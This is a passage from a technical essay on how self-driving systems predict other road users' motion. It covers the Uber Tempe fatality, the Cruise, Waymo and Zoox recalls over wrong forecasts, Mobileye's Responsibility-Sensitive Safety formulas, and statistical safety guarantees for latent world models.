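- distance from there to a standstill: 15.1²/(2 × 7) ≈ 16 m

The total is about 42 m, so the car could have stopped 32 m short of her. Braking at just under 3 m/s², which would hardly have alarmed passengers, would also have been enough. A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before the impact would still have come in time. The software instead predicted at that point that a bicycle would ride along the next lane.

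When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 23 m from the pedestrian. Stopping within Uber's braking limits would have taken about 40 m. The car could brake harder than those limits allowed. Police tests measured an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in about 21 m if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Real brakes take a moment to do so, so the car might still have hit her, but at a far lower speed.

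### Why nothing else stopped the car

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so in an emergency the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard. It did not alert the human operator during that second. If the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

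The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, or about 17 m/s. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under the same jerk limit, it would still have hit her at about 15 m/s. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 10 m/s. The one-second delay was therefore harmful mostly in combination with the slow build-up of braking.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had switched it off during self-driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated how that system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. The car avoided her in 17 of the variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests that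 even a very late reaction could have saved her if the car had braked hard.

The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

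Uber had no dedicated safety manager and had cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months before the crash. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. The company could have anticipated that its forecaster would need to handle pedestrians crossing there.

### Keeping the history

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also added mid-block crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians and stopped withholding braking in emergencies. When the company replayed the sensor data through the new version, the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It forecast that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough to avoid the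 crash.

This replay does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history, because the new version also contained other changes, as NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, notes. The new version also labelled Herzberg correctly, so the replay did not test what happens when the label keeps changing. The original log suggests that history alone might not have been enough. The label stayed "bicycle" for 1.1 seconds while she walked nearly 2 m sideways, yet the forecast still had her following the lane. The goal attached to the label seems to have outweighed her movement.

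Labels also change in systems other than Uber's. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that the most likely label changed for 2.1% of road users while they were under observation in a large dataset from Lyft. One was a pedestrian waiting to cross, whom the software mislabelled as a car. Replacing each label with the most common one over half a second corrected only 1 to 3% of the switches, so the errors were usually not brief. Ivanovic and colleagues instead gave the forecaster the probability of every label. In crowded Tokyo traffic, this reduced the average error over three seconds from 0.69 m to 0.65 m compared with using only the most likely label.

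Losing the history can do much more damage. *HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an established forecaster, QCNet, without the identities that link an object's detections over time. A forecast counted as a miss when even the best of six predicted paths ended more than 2 m from the object's true position. The miss rate rose from 16% to 52%. Retraining part of QCNet to cope without histories brought it down to 21%.

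The forecaster HiMAP does not need object identities. It stores maps of where objects were at each moment and works backwards from an object's current position to reconstruct its likely past. Its miss rate was 17%, and QCNet needed 1.3 to 1.4 seconds of new history to achieve a lower one. In Tempe, no label lasted longer than 1.1 seconds before the next change, so a forecaster with QCNet's recovery time would have had to restart each time before it caught up.

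*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) says that most forecasters are still trained on clean, unbroken histories. Its method attaches an uncertainty to every past position, and this uncertainty grows when several detections could belong to the same person. The method does not try to recover a history after the tracker has confused two identities.

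### Would a video model have predicted the crossing?

A video world model would not have needed to label Herzberg, so a change of label could not have made it discard information about her earlier movement. But the investigation does not show that such a model would have predicted that she would cross.

The cameras recorded the pedestrian much later than the other sensors detected her. She becomes visible in the forward camera's footage about two seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 38 m away. The car needed 29 m to stop at 7 m/s², but 42 m under Uber's jerk limit, so even a perfect prediction from the first frame that showed her would have come slightly too late for the car to stop within that limit. A more sensitive camera might have helped, since investigators who visited the site at night found that the streetlights lit her path well enough for a driver to see her. A model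 that predicts future lidar scans would also have had earlier data.

The model would then have had to predict her movement correctly. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) compared systems that use video to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. In its examples, most systems were right one to two seconds ahead but wrong three to four seconds ahead. Those pedestrians had not yet started crossing, whereas Herzberg was already in the road, so her case should have been easier. But the video models in *DriveOddsBench* were overconfident even in ordinary traffic, and someone walking a bicycle across a dark multi-lane road is presumably rare in training footage.

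Video models can also lose track of objects without a rule that causes it. *MemoBench* (2026) tested ten models that generate video of changing scenes and found that none reliably preserved objects while they were hidden from view. This differs from the Tempe failure because Herzberg was not hidden, but it shows that removing labels does not guarantee continuity. *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for generated driving video, separately scores whether each object keeps its identity from frame to frame.

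One advantage of Uber's design was that investigators could trace the failure to particular rules, because the log recorded a label and a predicted path at each stage. Uber's engineers could then rewrite those rules. Engineers can also save a video model's rollouts, and an investigator could check whether any of them showed a woman with a bicycle in the car's lane. If none did, the investigator would know that the prediction was wrong but would not have found a rule to change.

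## Robotaxi recalls over wrong forecasts, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2025, Cruise (then owned by General Motors), Waymo and Amazon's Zoox each recalled their robotaxi software after it wrongly forecast another vehicle's movement and a car crashed. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Robotaxi companies rarely send recalled cars to a workshop, because they own their fleets and can install new software themselves, often weeks before they file the report. The reports are a few pages long and contain far less than the Tempe log, but each gives the company's account of what its software predicted.

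### A bus whose front section was out of sight

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated city bus, which had two sections connected by a flexible joint. The bus had just pulled out from a stop in front of the car. The car's sensors detected both sections at first, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. Shortly afterwards, the bus began to slow down.

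According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which covers 300 systems, the software kept forecasting that the bus's hidden front section would move forward and the rear section would follow. The planner therefore received a path on which the bus kept moving away, and the car braked too late. Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* gives the impact speed as about 10 mph (4.5 m/s). A car braking at 7 m/s² needs 4.5²/(2 × 7) ≈ 1.4 m to stop from that speed, a distance it covers in about a sixth of a second at 20 mph. If the bus had already stopped when the car hit it, braking even slightly earlier might have prevented the collision.

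The camera frames would have shown the back of the bus getting closer, and the lidar could measure the shrinking gap. So the evidence was available without video prediction, but the forecaster gave more weight to the expected movement of the front section, which it could no longer observe. The two sections are joined, so the movement of either one is evidence of how the other is moving. By Cruise's account, the software inferred the rear's movement from the front's but did not use the rear's slowing to infer that the front was slowing too.

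A simpler forecast that assumed constant velocity for the visible rear section would have worked better here. With that velocity updated ten times a second, the forecast would have tracked the slowdown with little delay. Cruise's software relied on old measurements for too long, which is the opposite of the error in Tempe, where the software discarded them too readily.

### A pickup towed backwards

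On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's front wheels, now at the back, pointed to one side, so it trailed at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

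Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 systems, that the software may have incorrectly predicted the pickup's future motion. In a statement reproduced by Autonomous Vehicle International, the company blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

A vehicle's heading almost always matches its direction of travel (or is directly opposite, in reverse), because wheels normally roll rather than slide sideways. Waymo did not describe the path its software predicted, but a calculation shows how large the error can be. If a towed vehicle moves at 10 m/s with its body pointing 15° away from its direction of travel, a forecast that sends it along its heading places it 10 × 2 × sin 15° ≈ 5.2 m to the side of its true path after two seconds. That is about one and a half lane widths, so the planner would receive a forecast of a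 clear lane while the real vehicle was still blocking it.

The images would have shown the tow truck, the pickup facing the wrong way and the constant angle between them. The pickup's recorded positions also showed its direction of travel, regardless of its heading, so a constant-velocity forecast would have kept it in the lane. A video model has no built-in rule about headings and could continue the movement in the frames. But if its training footage contained few vehicles towed like this, the pickup might gradually change in the predicted frames into something more common in that footage.

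Cruise's and Waymo's software each misrepresented a vehicle by relying on assumptions about how vehicles move that did not apply to it.

### A car creeping out of a driveway

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covers 270 systems, describes a car that edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. When the robotaxi was travelling above 40 mph, its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane.

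A box with a position, heading and speed describes such a car well, and a forecaster can easily include both "drives on" and "stops" among its modes. Camera images from before the car stopped may not have shown which it would do either. The driver's gaze or the angle of the front wheels can be a clue, but a driver who is edging out may not have decided yet. The best possible forecast at that moment was both modes with realistic probabilities.

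Predicting that a car will enter the lane sounds cautious, but it also implies that the car will soon leave the place where it is now. Zoox did not describe the path that its planner chose. One way such a forecast can cause a crash is by making it look safe to pass behind the other car. If p is the probability that the car drives on, a planner that weighs risks should choose this path only if:

(1 − p) × cost of a collision < cost of braking early

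If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as braking early, the planner should brake unless p, the probability that the creeping car keeps moving, is above 0.999. Suppose one creeping car in ten actually stops. The correct p is then 0.9, so the planner should brake, but it won't if the forecaster outputs 0.9995. A planner that considers only the most likely mode won't brake even when the forecaster correctly outputs 0.9.

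The 40 mph threshold probably has to do with stopping distance. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 13 m to stop from 30 mph and 29 m from 45 mph. At the lower speed, the planner has more time to recover once the other car stops and the forecast changes.

A video world model can make the same error if all its rollouts show the creeping car pulling out. The models in *DriveOddsBench* were overconfident in this way.

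### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Two of Waymo's 2026 recalls involve hazards that even a perfect trajectory forecast would not have revealed. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away.

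The flood affected how the vehicle could physically move, whereas a trajectory forecast defines where it could collide with other objects. A planner normally assumes that the tyres grip the road and that the car goes where it steers, and neither holds in deep, fast-moving water. An action-conditioned video model could in principle predict the car floating away, if it had learned from its training what floods do to cars. But the surface of the water often hides its depth, so the images might not contain enough information to distinguish shallow water from deep.

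The other recall covers 3,871 systems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of cars entering freeway construction zones. In six cases, in Phoenix in April, cars drove past signs saying a ramp was closed. In the other seven, all in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, cars drove between the cones that marked off a lane. Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

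A forecaster could correctly predict that the cones would stay in place and the closed lane would remain empty. A planner that checked only for collisions would then rate the lane highly, and a generated video of the car driving down it would look just as safe. The cameras could record the signs and cones, but the system also has to work out that they prohibit entry and give that prohibition enough weight against other risks. Predicting more of the scene would not correct that weight if it were too low.

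### The argument from traceable errors

The recalls over wrong forecasts support a safety argument for predicting object trajectories. When a model predicts a path for each road user, engineers can compare it with the path the road user took and find the wrong prediction. They can then describe when the error occurs, reproduce it in a simulator, change the software and check that the error is gone.

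Zoox's response followed these steps closely. The company stopped all driverless operations after the crash. Within two days, it had found through simulation and analysis that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, so it resumed service in lower-speed areas. It identified the root cause on the third day and had new software on every car on public roads by the ninth. Cruise identified the bus problem and updated its fleet in two days. It also specified that the error occurs when the software first detects both sections of an articulated vehicle, the rear section then fully hides the front, and the vehicle slows down close to the car within a few seconds.

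In 2025, Waymo traced a more complicated error in which its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove off too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an existing feature moved the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo fixed this by preventing the feature from taking priority over waiting for the bus. The cause would probably have been harder to find if the software had not predicted intentions as a separate step.

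The time from the first known event to a fix varied widely:

| Recall | Systems | First known event | Fix on all affected cars | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus | 300 | 23 March 2023 | 25 March 2023 | 2 |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 32 |
| Zoox, creeping car | 270 | 8 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 9 |
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 |
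| Waymo, construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 |
| Waymo, floods | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | none when filed | – |

(Waymo began installing the pickup fix after nine days. After the flood, it restricted where and when its cars could drive on the same day, while it worked on a permanent fix.)

Guzman (2023), in *Cruise's recent recall shows how AVs could affect buses*, reports that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, presented the quick update as a benefit of autonomous technology. This benefit doesn't depend on object forecasts, since a company could send a retrained video model to its cars just as quickly. Object forecasts mainly help earlier, when engineers must find out what went wrong and state the conditions in which it will happen again.

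Engineers can find and correct an error of representation more easily than an error of confidence. They can identify and change an assumption such as "the rear section follows the hidden front section." But if a forecaster gives a 0.95 probability that a car will drive on and the car stops, the forecast may still have been correct, since the car should stop in 1 of 20 such cases. To show that the forecaster is overconfident, engineers need many similar encounters, real or simulated. They would have to test a video model in much the same way, and also count the outcomes in its generated videos.

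People outside the companies also learn much less than the engineers do. In the Cruise and Waymo forecast recalls, the companies left the form's "description of the cause" field empty or marked it "not reported", although they explained some of the cause elsewhere on the form. Zoox filled it in by repeating that the prediction was overconfident. When asked how the new software differed from the old, Cruise said only that it was "a new release". The public can read what went wrong but has to rely on the company's claim that the fix works.

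### Cases the patches did not cover

The main reply to this argument is that each patch covers a case that a car has already encountered. The second Waymo car hit the pickup minutes after the first, so even a nine-day fix came too late to prevent that crash. Both cars ran the same software and made the same mistake. Human drivers also make mistakes, but they do not all share the same assumptions about towed vehicles.

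The bus, the pickup and the creeping car are three different kinds of case, as one would expect if the patches prevent repeats. This is little evidence of how many other kinds remain, which depends partly on how general each patch is. If Waymo trained its forecaster to recognise pickups on tow trucks, the fix covers little else. It should also cover a car sliding on ice if the forecaster now relies on observed motion over heading whenever the two disagree. Waymo did not specify in its report which kind of change it made.

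General patches can also cause new errors. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection before something temporarily hid the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo's software seems to have stopped accounting for the hidden officer too soon, the opposite of Cruise's error of relying for too long on something its software could no longer detect. A general rule to give less weight to hidden objects would have helped with the bus but made the error with the officer more likely.

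Software updates introduced some of the faults. The code behind the bus crash was released on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision. The school-bus problem appeared when Waymo changed its forecaster but kept an older rule that used the forecasts. Engineers therefore have to test each new forecaster with the rest of the planner, as well as measuring its accuracy separately.

An explanation of past errors can be correct but incomplete. After Waymo installed its school-bus fix, the NTSB opened an investigation into further incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that NHTSA began a review of the fix in November 2026, and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*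 (St-Pierre, 2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and includes Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March. The fix may have been inadequate, or the cars may have had a second fault with the same result. The review offers some support for the argument from traceable errors, because Waymo's written explanation gave the regulator a specific claim to check.

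The construction-zone fix had a similar outcome. Waymo's cars resumed freeway driving in late June, but Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Without the number of freeway miles driven, these counts cannot show whether the June update made such incidents rarer. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. The company then stopped freeway rides across the country. Waymo issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, and Claims Journal reported in late November that it was still working on the fix.

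Retraining a video model on footage of towed pickups would also mainly improve its predictions about towed pickups. Video models might still have an advantage if varied training footage prepares them for more unusual cases. The recalls provide no evidence either way, because none of the reports describes a car that planned with generated video.

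## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a collision rule that needs object positions

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a safety argument from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS does not require a correct forecast of what another driver will do. The car assumes that others may behave as badly as certain numerical limits allow, and keeps enough distance to cope. One such limit is the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead. RSS should protect the car in every case within the limits, whereas a recall patch repairs the forecast for cases like the last crash. To apply RSS, the software has to know where each road user is and how fast it is moving.

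Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an alternative to proving safety through road testing. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of driving and aimed for a rate a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would require repeating the test.

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

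1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give. A green light does not entitle a car to hit one that is stuck in the junction.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another.

### The minimum following distance

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at speed v behind a car travelling at v_f. In the worst case within the limits, the car ahead suddenly brakes at b_max while the ego vehicle is accelerating at a. The ego vehicle keeps accelerating for its response time ρ and then brakes at b_min, the least braking it can count on. Three distances matter:

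- what the ego vehicle covers before it brakes: vρ + ½aρ²
- what it covers while braking from its new speed, v + ρa: (v + ρa)²/(2b_min)
- what the car ahead covers while braking: v_f²/(2b_max)

The gap must make up the difference:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, d is zero. The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough when b_min is smaller than b_max, because once the cars reach the same speed, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped.

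With both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m

At that speed, 40 m is a two-second gap. Changing one value at a time gives:

| Change | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Car ahead travels at 18 m/s | 45 m |
| Car ahead is stationary | 65 m |
| Car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Ego vehicle can count on braking at 6 m/s² | 22 m |
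| Response time is 1 s | 57 m |

An error in the measured position can reduce the safety margin by the same amount. If the car ahead is 37 m away but the software places it at 41 m, the check passes, and in the worst case the ego vehicle hits the other car at about 5 m/s (19 km/h). Errors in speed can have a larger effect. If the software calculates speed from two positions half a second apart and one of them is wrong by a metre, the speed is wrong by 2 m/s, which changes the required distance by almost 5 m.

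When the gap falls below d, the ego vehicle has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is long enough again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this the proper response and prove by induction that it works. The car starts with a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes too short, the response either restores it or stops the car without a collision, so the same argument applies the next time. The car can therefore check current positions and speeds repeatedly as it drives, instead of predicting the whole trip. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, to confirm the proof for cars following one another.

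The software checks each road user separately and applies the strictest resulting limit. For ten road users, it runs ten checks instead of considering the many combinations of movements in a joint forecast.

### Why the rule uses bounds instead of forecasts

The proof has to hold at every step, so it uses a bound, which covers every behaviour within it, however unlikely. The most likely forecast for a car on an open road is that it will keep its speed. A planner that relied on this forecast could follow a few metres behind, and the forecast would nearly always be right. But if the planner checks its forecast ten times a second, and each forecast has an independent one-in-a-million chance of omitting what happens next, an error occurs about every 28 hours of driving. Mobileye also avoids relying on forecasts because it considers predicting human behaviour unmanageable.

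In the earlier example, a pedestrian stands 45 m ahead of the car and 3 m from its lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate their rule with a pedestrian who has a response time of 0.5 s and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s². With those values, the same formula gives the distance she can move before stopping as 0.5 m from a standstill, or 2.6 m if she is already walking at 1.5 m/s. While she stands still, she can't reach the lane and the car may drive on. If she starts walking, the lane is within reach after 0.3 s. The car, travelling at 15 m/s, needs 40 m to be sure of stopping and is that far from her after 0.35 s. It must therefore be braking by 0.85 s, and at 4 m/s² it stops about 4 m short of her. The car responds the same way whether her probability of crossing was 0.3 or 0.01.

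A bound would also have helped with the articulated bus in the Cruise recall, because RSS would have required the car to brake once the measured gap to the bus's visible rear section became too short.

RSS contains one simple forecast. If another driver fails to respond properly, the fifth rule requires the ego vehicle to look for a way to avoid a collision, on the assumption that the other vehicle will keep its current acceleration or keep braking until it stops.

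### IEEE 2846: a list of what to assume

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions that developers must consider when choosing the bounds. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard covers common situations and the kinds of road user in each. When the self-driving car is following another vehicle, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead. When the car is beside another vehicle, the assumptions cover that vehicle's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. For a pedestrian crossing the road, they include walking speed and how quickly the pedestrian can change direction.

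The overview gives these limits as symbols, without values. Existing rules offered little help in choosing values, though a German regulation allowed developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Research on pedestrians gave speeds from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A car could hardly move if it assumed that a pedestrian might run out at that maximum speed from behind every parked van.

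IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) gives guidance on choosing the values and updating them as a situation develops. The working group warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE approved an amendment to the standard itself in 2025.

### What RSS guarantees

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety guarantees that a car which always responds properly will not cause a crash, provided that its software detects every relevant road user and measures their positions and speeds correctly, those road users stay within the bounds, and the car can brake as hard as assumed.

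"Cause" has a special meaning here. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a road user responsible for a crash if it did not respond properly, so part of the guarantee is true by definition. They still had to prove that no collision can happen if everyone responds properly. Where nothing blocks the view, then, at least one party to any collision must have broken the rules.

A car can follow RSS and still hit someone. Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk on green while a pedestrian waits at a red light. The car is allowed to assume that she will keep waiting, so it can continue at normal speed. If she steps out too late for it to stop, the car is not responsible for the collision under RSS. In another example, a car suddenly swerves around a stationary vehicle, revealing it to the car behind. The car behind was allowed to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was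 in front. If it cannot stop in time, neither it nor the stationary vehicle is clearly responsible for the collision.

### Objections and Mobileye's replies

RSS cannot protect road users if the software fails to detect them or gets their speed wrong. In Tempe, Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg's position but repeatedly lost track of her speed. With the pedestrian values above, an RSS check using her true walking speed of about 1.8 m/s would have flagged her when she was 3.1 m from the car's lane, roughly 3.4 seconds before impact. With a speed of zero, the check would have flagged her at 0.5 m, about two seconds before impact, which was too late for the car to stop within Uber's limits.

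Mobileye's reply is to use several independent perception systems. In the 2017 design, three subsystems vote on whether a situation is dangerous, so two must be wrong for the car to make a mistake. If each has a probability p per hour of missing a danger, and the same probability of a false alarm, then:

probability of a dangerous error per hour ≤ 6cp²

Here c is 1 if the subsystems fail independently and larger if they tend to fail together. With c = 1, a target of one error in a billion hours allows each subsystem one miss in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that around 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to test each one.

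Such a test provides little information about c. If c were 1,000, the error rate could be as high as one in a million hours, the paper's figure for fatal accidents with human drivers. Yet any two subsystems would miss the same danger only about once in 6 million hours, so 100,000 hours of testing would probably not reveal the problem. The case for independence therefore rests on physical reasoning. For example, bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects affect radar but not cameras.

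Mobileye now states its overall goal as eliminating unreasonable risk and achieving a failure rate at least as good as that of human drivers (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*).

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated following distances at 25 m/s for various road conditions and got results from 1.4 m to 727 m. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the research. The longest distance applies to an ego vehicle on ice behind a car whose tyres grip well. Assuming the worst case on every road would make the car useless, but any narrower bound on the conditions can turn out to be wrong.

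Koopman and colleagues also found that the original formula can require too little distance when the ego vehicle has the better brakes, because the cars can collide before either has stopped. For example, an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² after a response time of 0.5 s, during which it does not accelerate. The car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The formula requires 21 m between them, but the distance would shrink by 23.5 m before their speeds match, so they collide. They add a term to the formula for such cases.

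One proposal for setting the bounds is to divide driving conditions into many small categories, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and prove safety within each one. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right category, and probabilities can help with that. For example, a ball rolling into the street makes a child more likely to follow, so the car should switch to more cautious bounds. A list of object boxes might not include the ball, so camera images could help choose the bounds even if the rule itself uses only positions and speeds.

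Mobileye replies that each country can set the values, as it does with speed limits. That would make the trade-off public, but the chosen values still might not hold for every driver.

**Over-caution.** If the rule assumed that the car ahead could stop instantly, the required distance in the first example would rise from 40 m to 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this assumption would prevent normal traffic, so they chose adjustable bounds. They also let a car assume that hidden pedestrians will not dash into the road. Each such allowance makes the car more useful but leaves some crashes outside the guarantee. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up from Mobileye, argues that the method can prevent crashes without holding up traffic, and extends it to driver assistance.

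A related complaint is that RSS divides situations sharply into safe and dangerous. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns responsibility mainly with a model that brakes gradually, because drivers do too. It keeps RSS as an additional check.

RSS lets a car merge if the driver behind can still brake in time. If the car had to wait for a gap in which nobody else slowed down, it might never join a busy road. But if the ego vehicle merges at 15 m/s in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the earlier values require a gap of 51 m behind it. If the other driver takes 1.5 s to respond, the gap must be 84 m, which is rare in heavy traffic. Mobileye again proposes adjusting the bounds, for instance by assuming that the other driver will brake harder. If the driver brakes less hard than assumed, the cars could collide.

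### Could the check run on generated frames?

RSS applies to the present scene, so a car could plan with a video world model and still check each action against the objects its sensors detect. The car would need an object detector alongside the video model, and the safety guarantee would come from the detector and the rule. Waymo's cars likewise check planned paths onboard.

Generated frames would matter if the planner used them to check whether an action that is safe now leads to a dangerous situation two seconds later. Software would have to find the road users in the frames, work out their speeds and their distances in metres, and assign them to lanes. An error of a few pixels can amount to metres at long range, and the following-distance example shows how much an error of one metre matters when the software calculates speed from position. If the video model leaves out a car, the software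 can't apply the rule to that car, and a dangerous action may pass the check. Any guarantee would therefore depend on the video model and the measuring software as well as on the rule.

Even with perfect measurements, the original proof would not hold. RSS can assume the worst case from the generated frame onwards, but the two seconds before that frame are only one sample of what might happen. Drawing more samples might still not produce a dangerous outcome, given how overconfident the models in *DriveOddsBench* were.

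### Statistical guarantees for latent futures

Researchers have begun to derive guarantees for planners that predict a latent future, without recovering objects at all. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, train a model to turn camera images into a feature vector and to predict how a robot's action will change it. They then measure the prediction errors on n recorded steps that they kept out of training. For a plan of T steps with an allowed failure probability δ, they sort these errors and take the one at position:

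⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ/T)⌉

This method, conformal prediction, gives a bound that the error at each new step exceeds with probability at most δ/T. The planner surrounds its predicted path with a margin based on the bound, and the true path stays inside the margin for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. A second network, trained on labelled images, judges whether everything within the margin is safe. Nath and colleagues limit this network's error rate in a similar way.

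In one simulated task, a robot arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. A planner with a safety margin kept the gripper below the limit in 94% of trials, compared with 25 to 31% for planners that used the same safety network without a margin. Planning took about 0.36 s per step, too slow for a car that replans ten times a second.

Two conditions make this guarantee hard to transfer to roads. The errors during use must come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, but a car may encounter a towed pickup unlike anything in its recordings. The method also needs at least T/δ − 1 recorded steps. For a plan of 20 steps, a 5% failure probability requires 399 recorded steps, and a one-in-a-billion probability requires about 20 billion. This data problem led Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to a formal rule.

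Filters that block actions whose predicted latent future looks unsafe can also be too cautious. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tested such filters in one simulated environment. Filters that used the planner's own features blocked so many safe actions that the planner missed most of its goals. With a separate network trained to encode safety, the filter prevented most collisions and the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. To handle prediction errors, *When World Models Lie* (2026) makes the filter more cautious when recent predictions have been wrong. The filter can adjust only after some wrong predictions, and on a road one may be enough to cause a crash.

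*JEPA-Shield* (2026) combines latent prediction with an explicit check of physical limits. It treats useful visual predictions and reliable safety checks as separate requirements, and bases the checks on physical quantities, as RSS does.

For driving, *SAFER* (2026) extends a world model with a network that estimates the probability of a collision along each candidate path. The paper tests how early the network warns of recorded collisions, using the actions the drivers took. The planner weighs this probability against progress, much as a planner weighs the modes of a trajectory forecast, and does not reject every path above a fixed limit. It offers no guarantee of the kind that RSS provides.

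## Drive-WM: choosing a manoeuvre by generating video of each option

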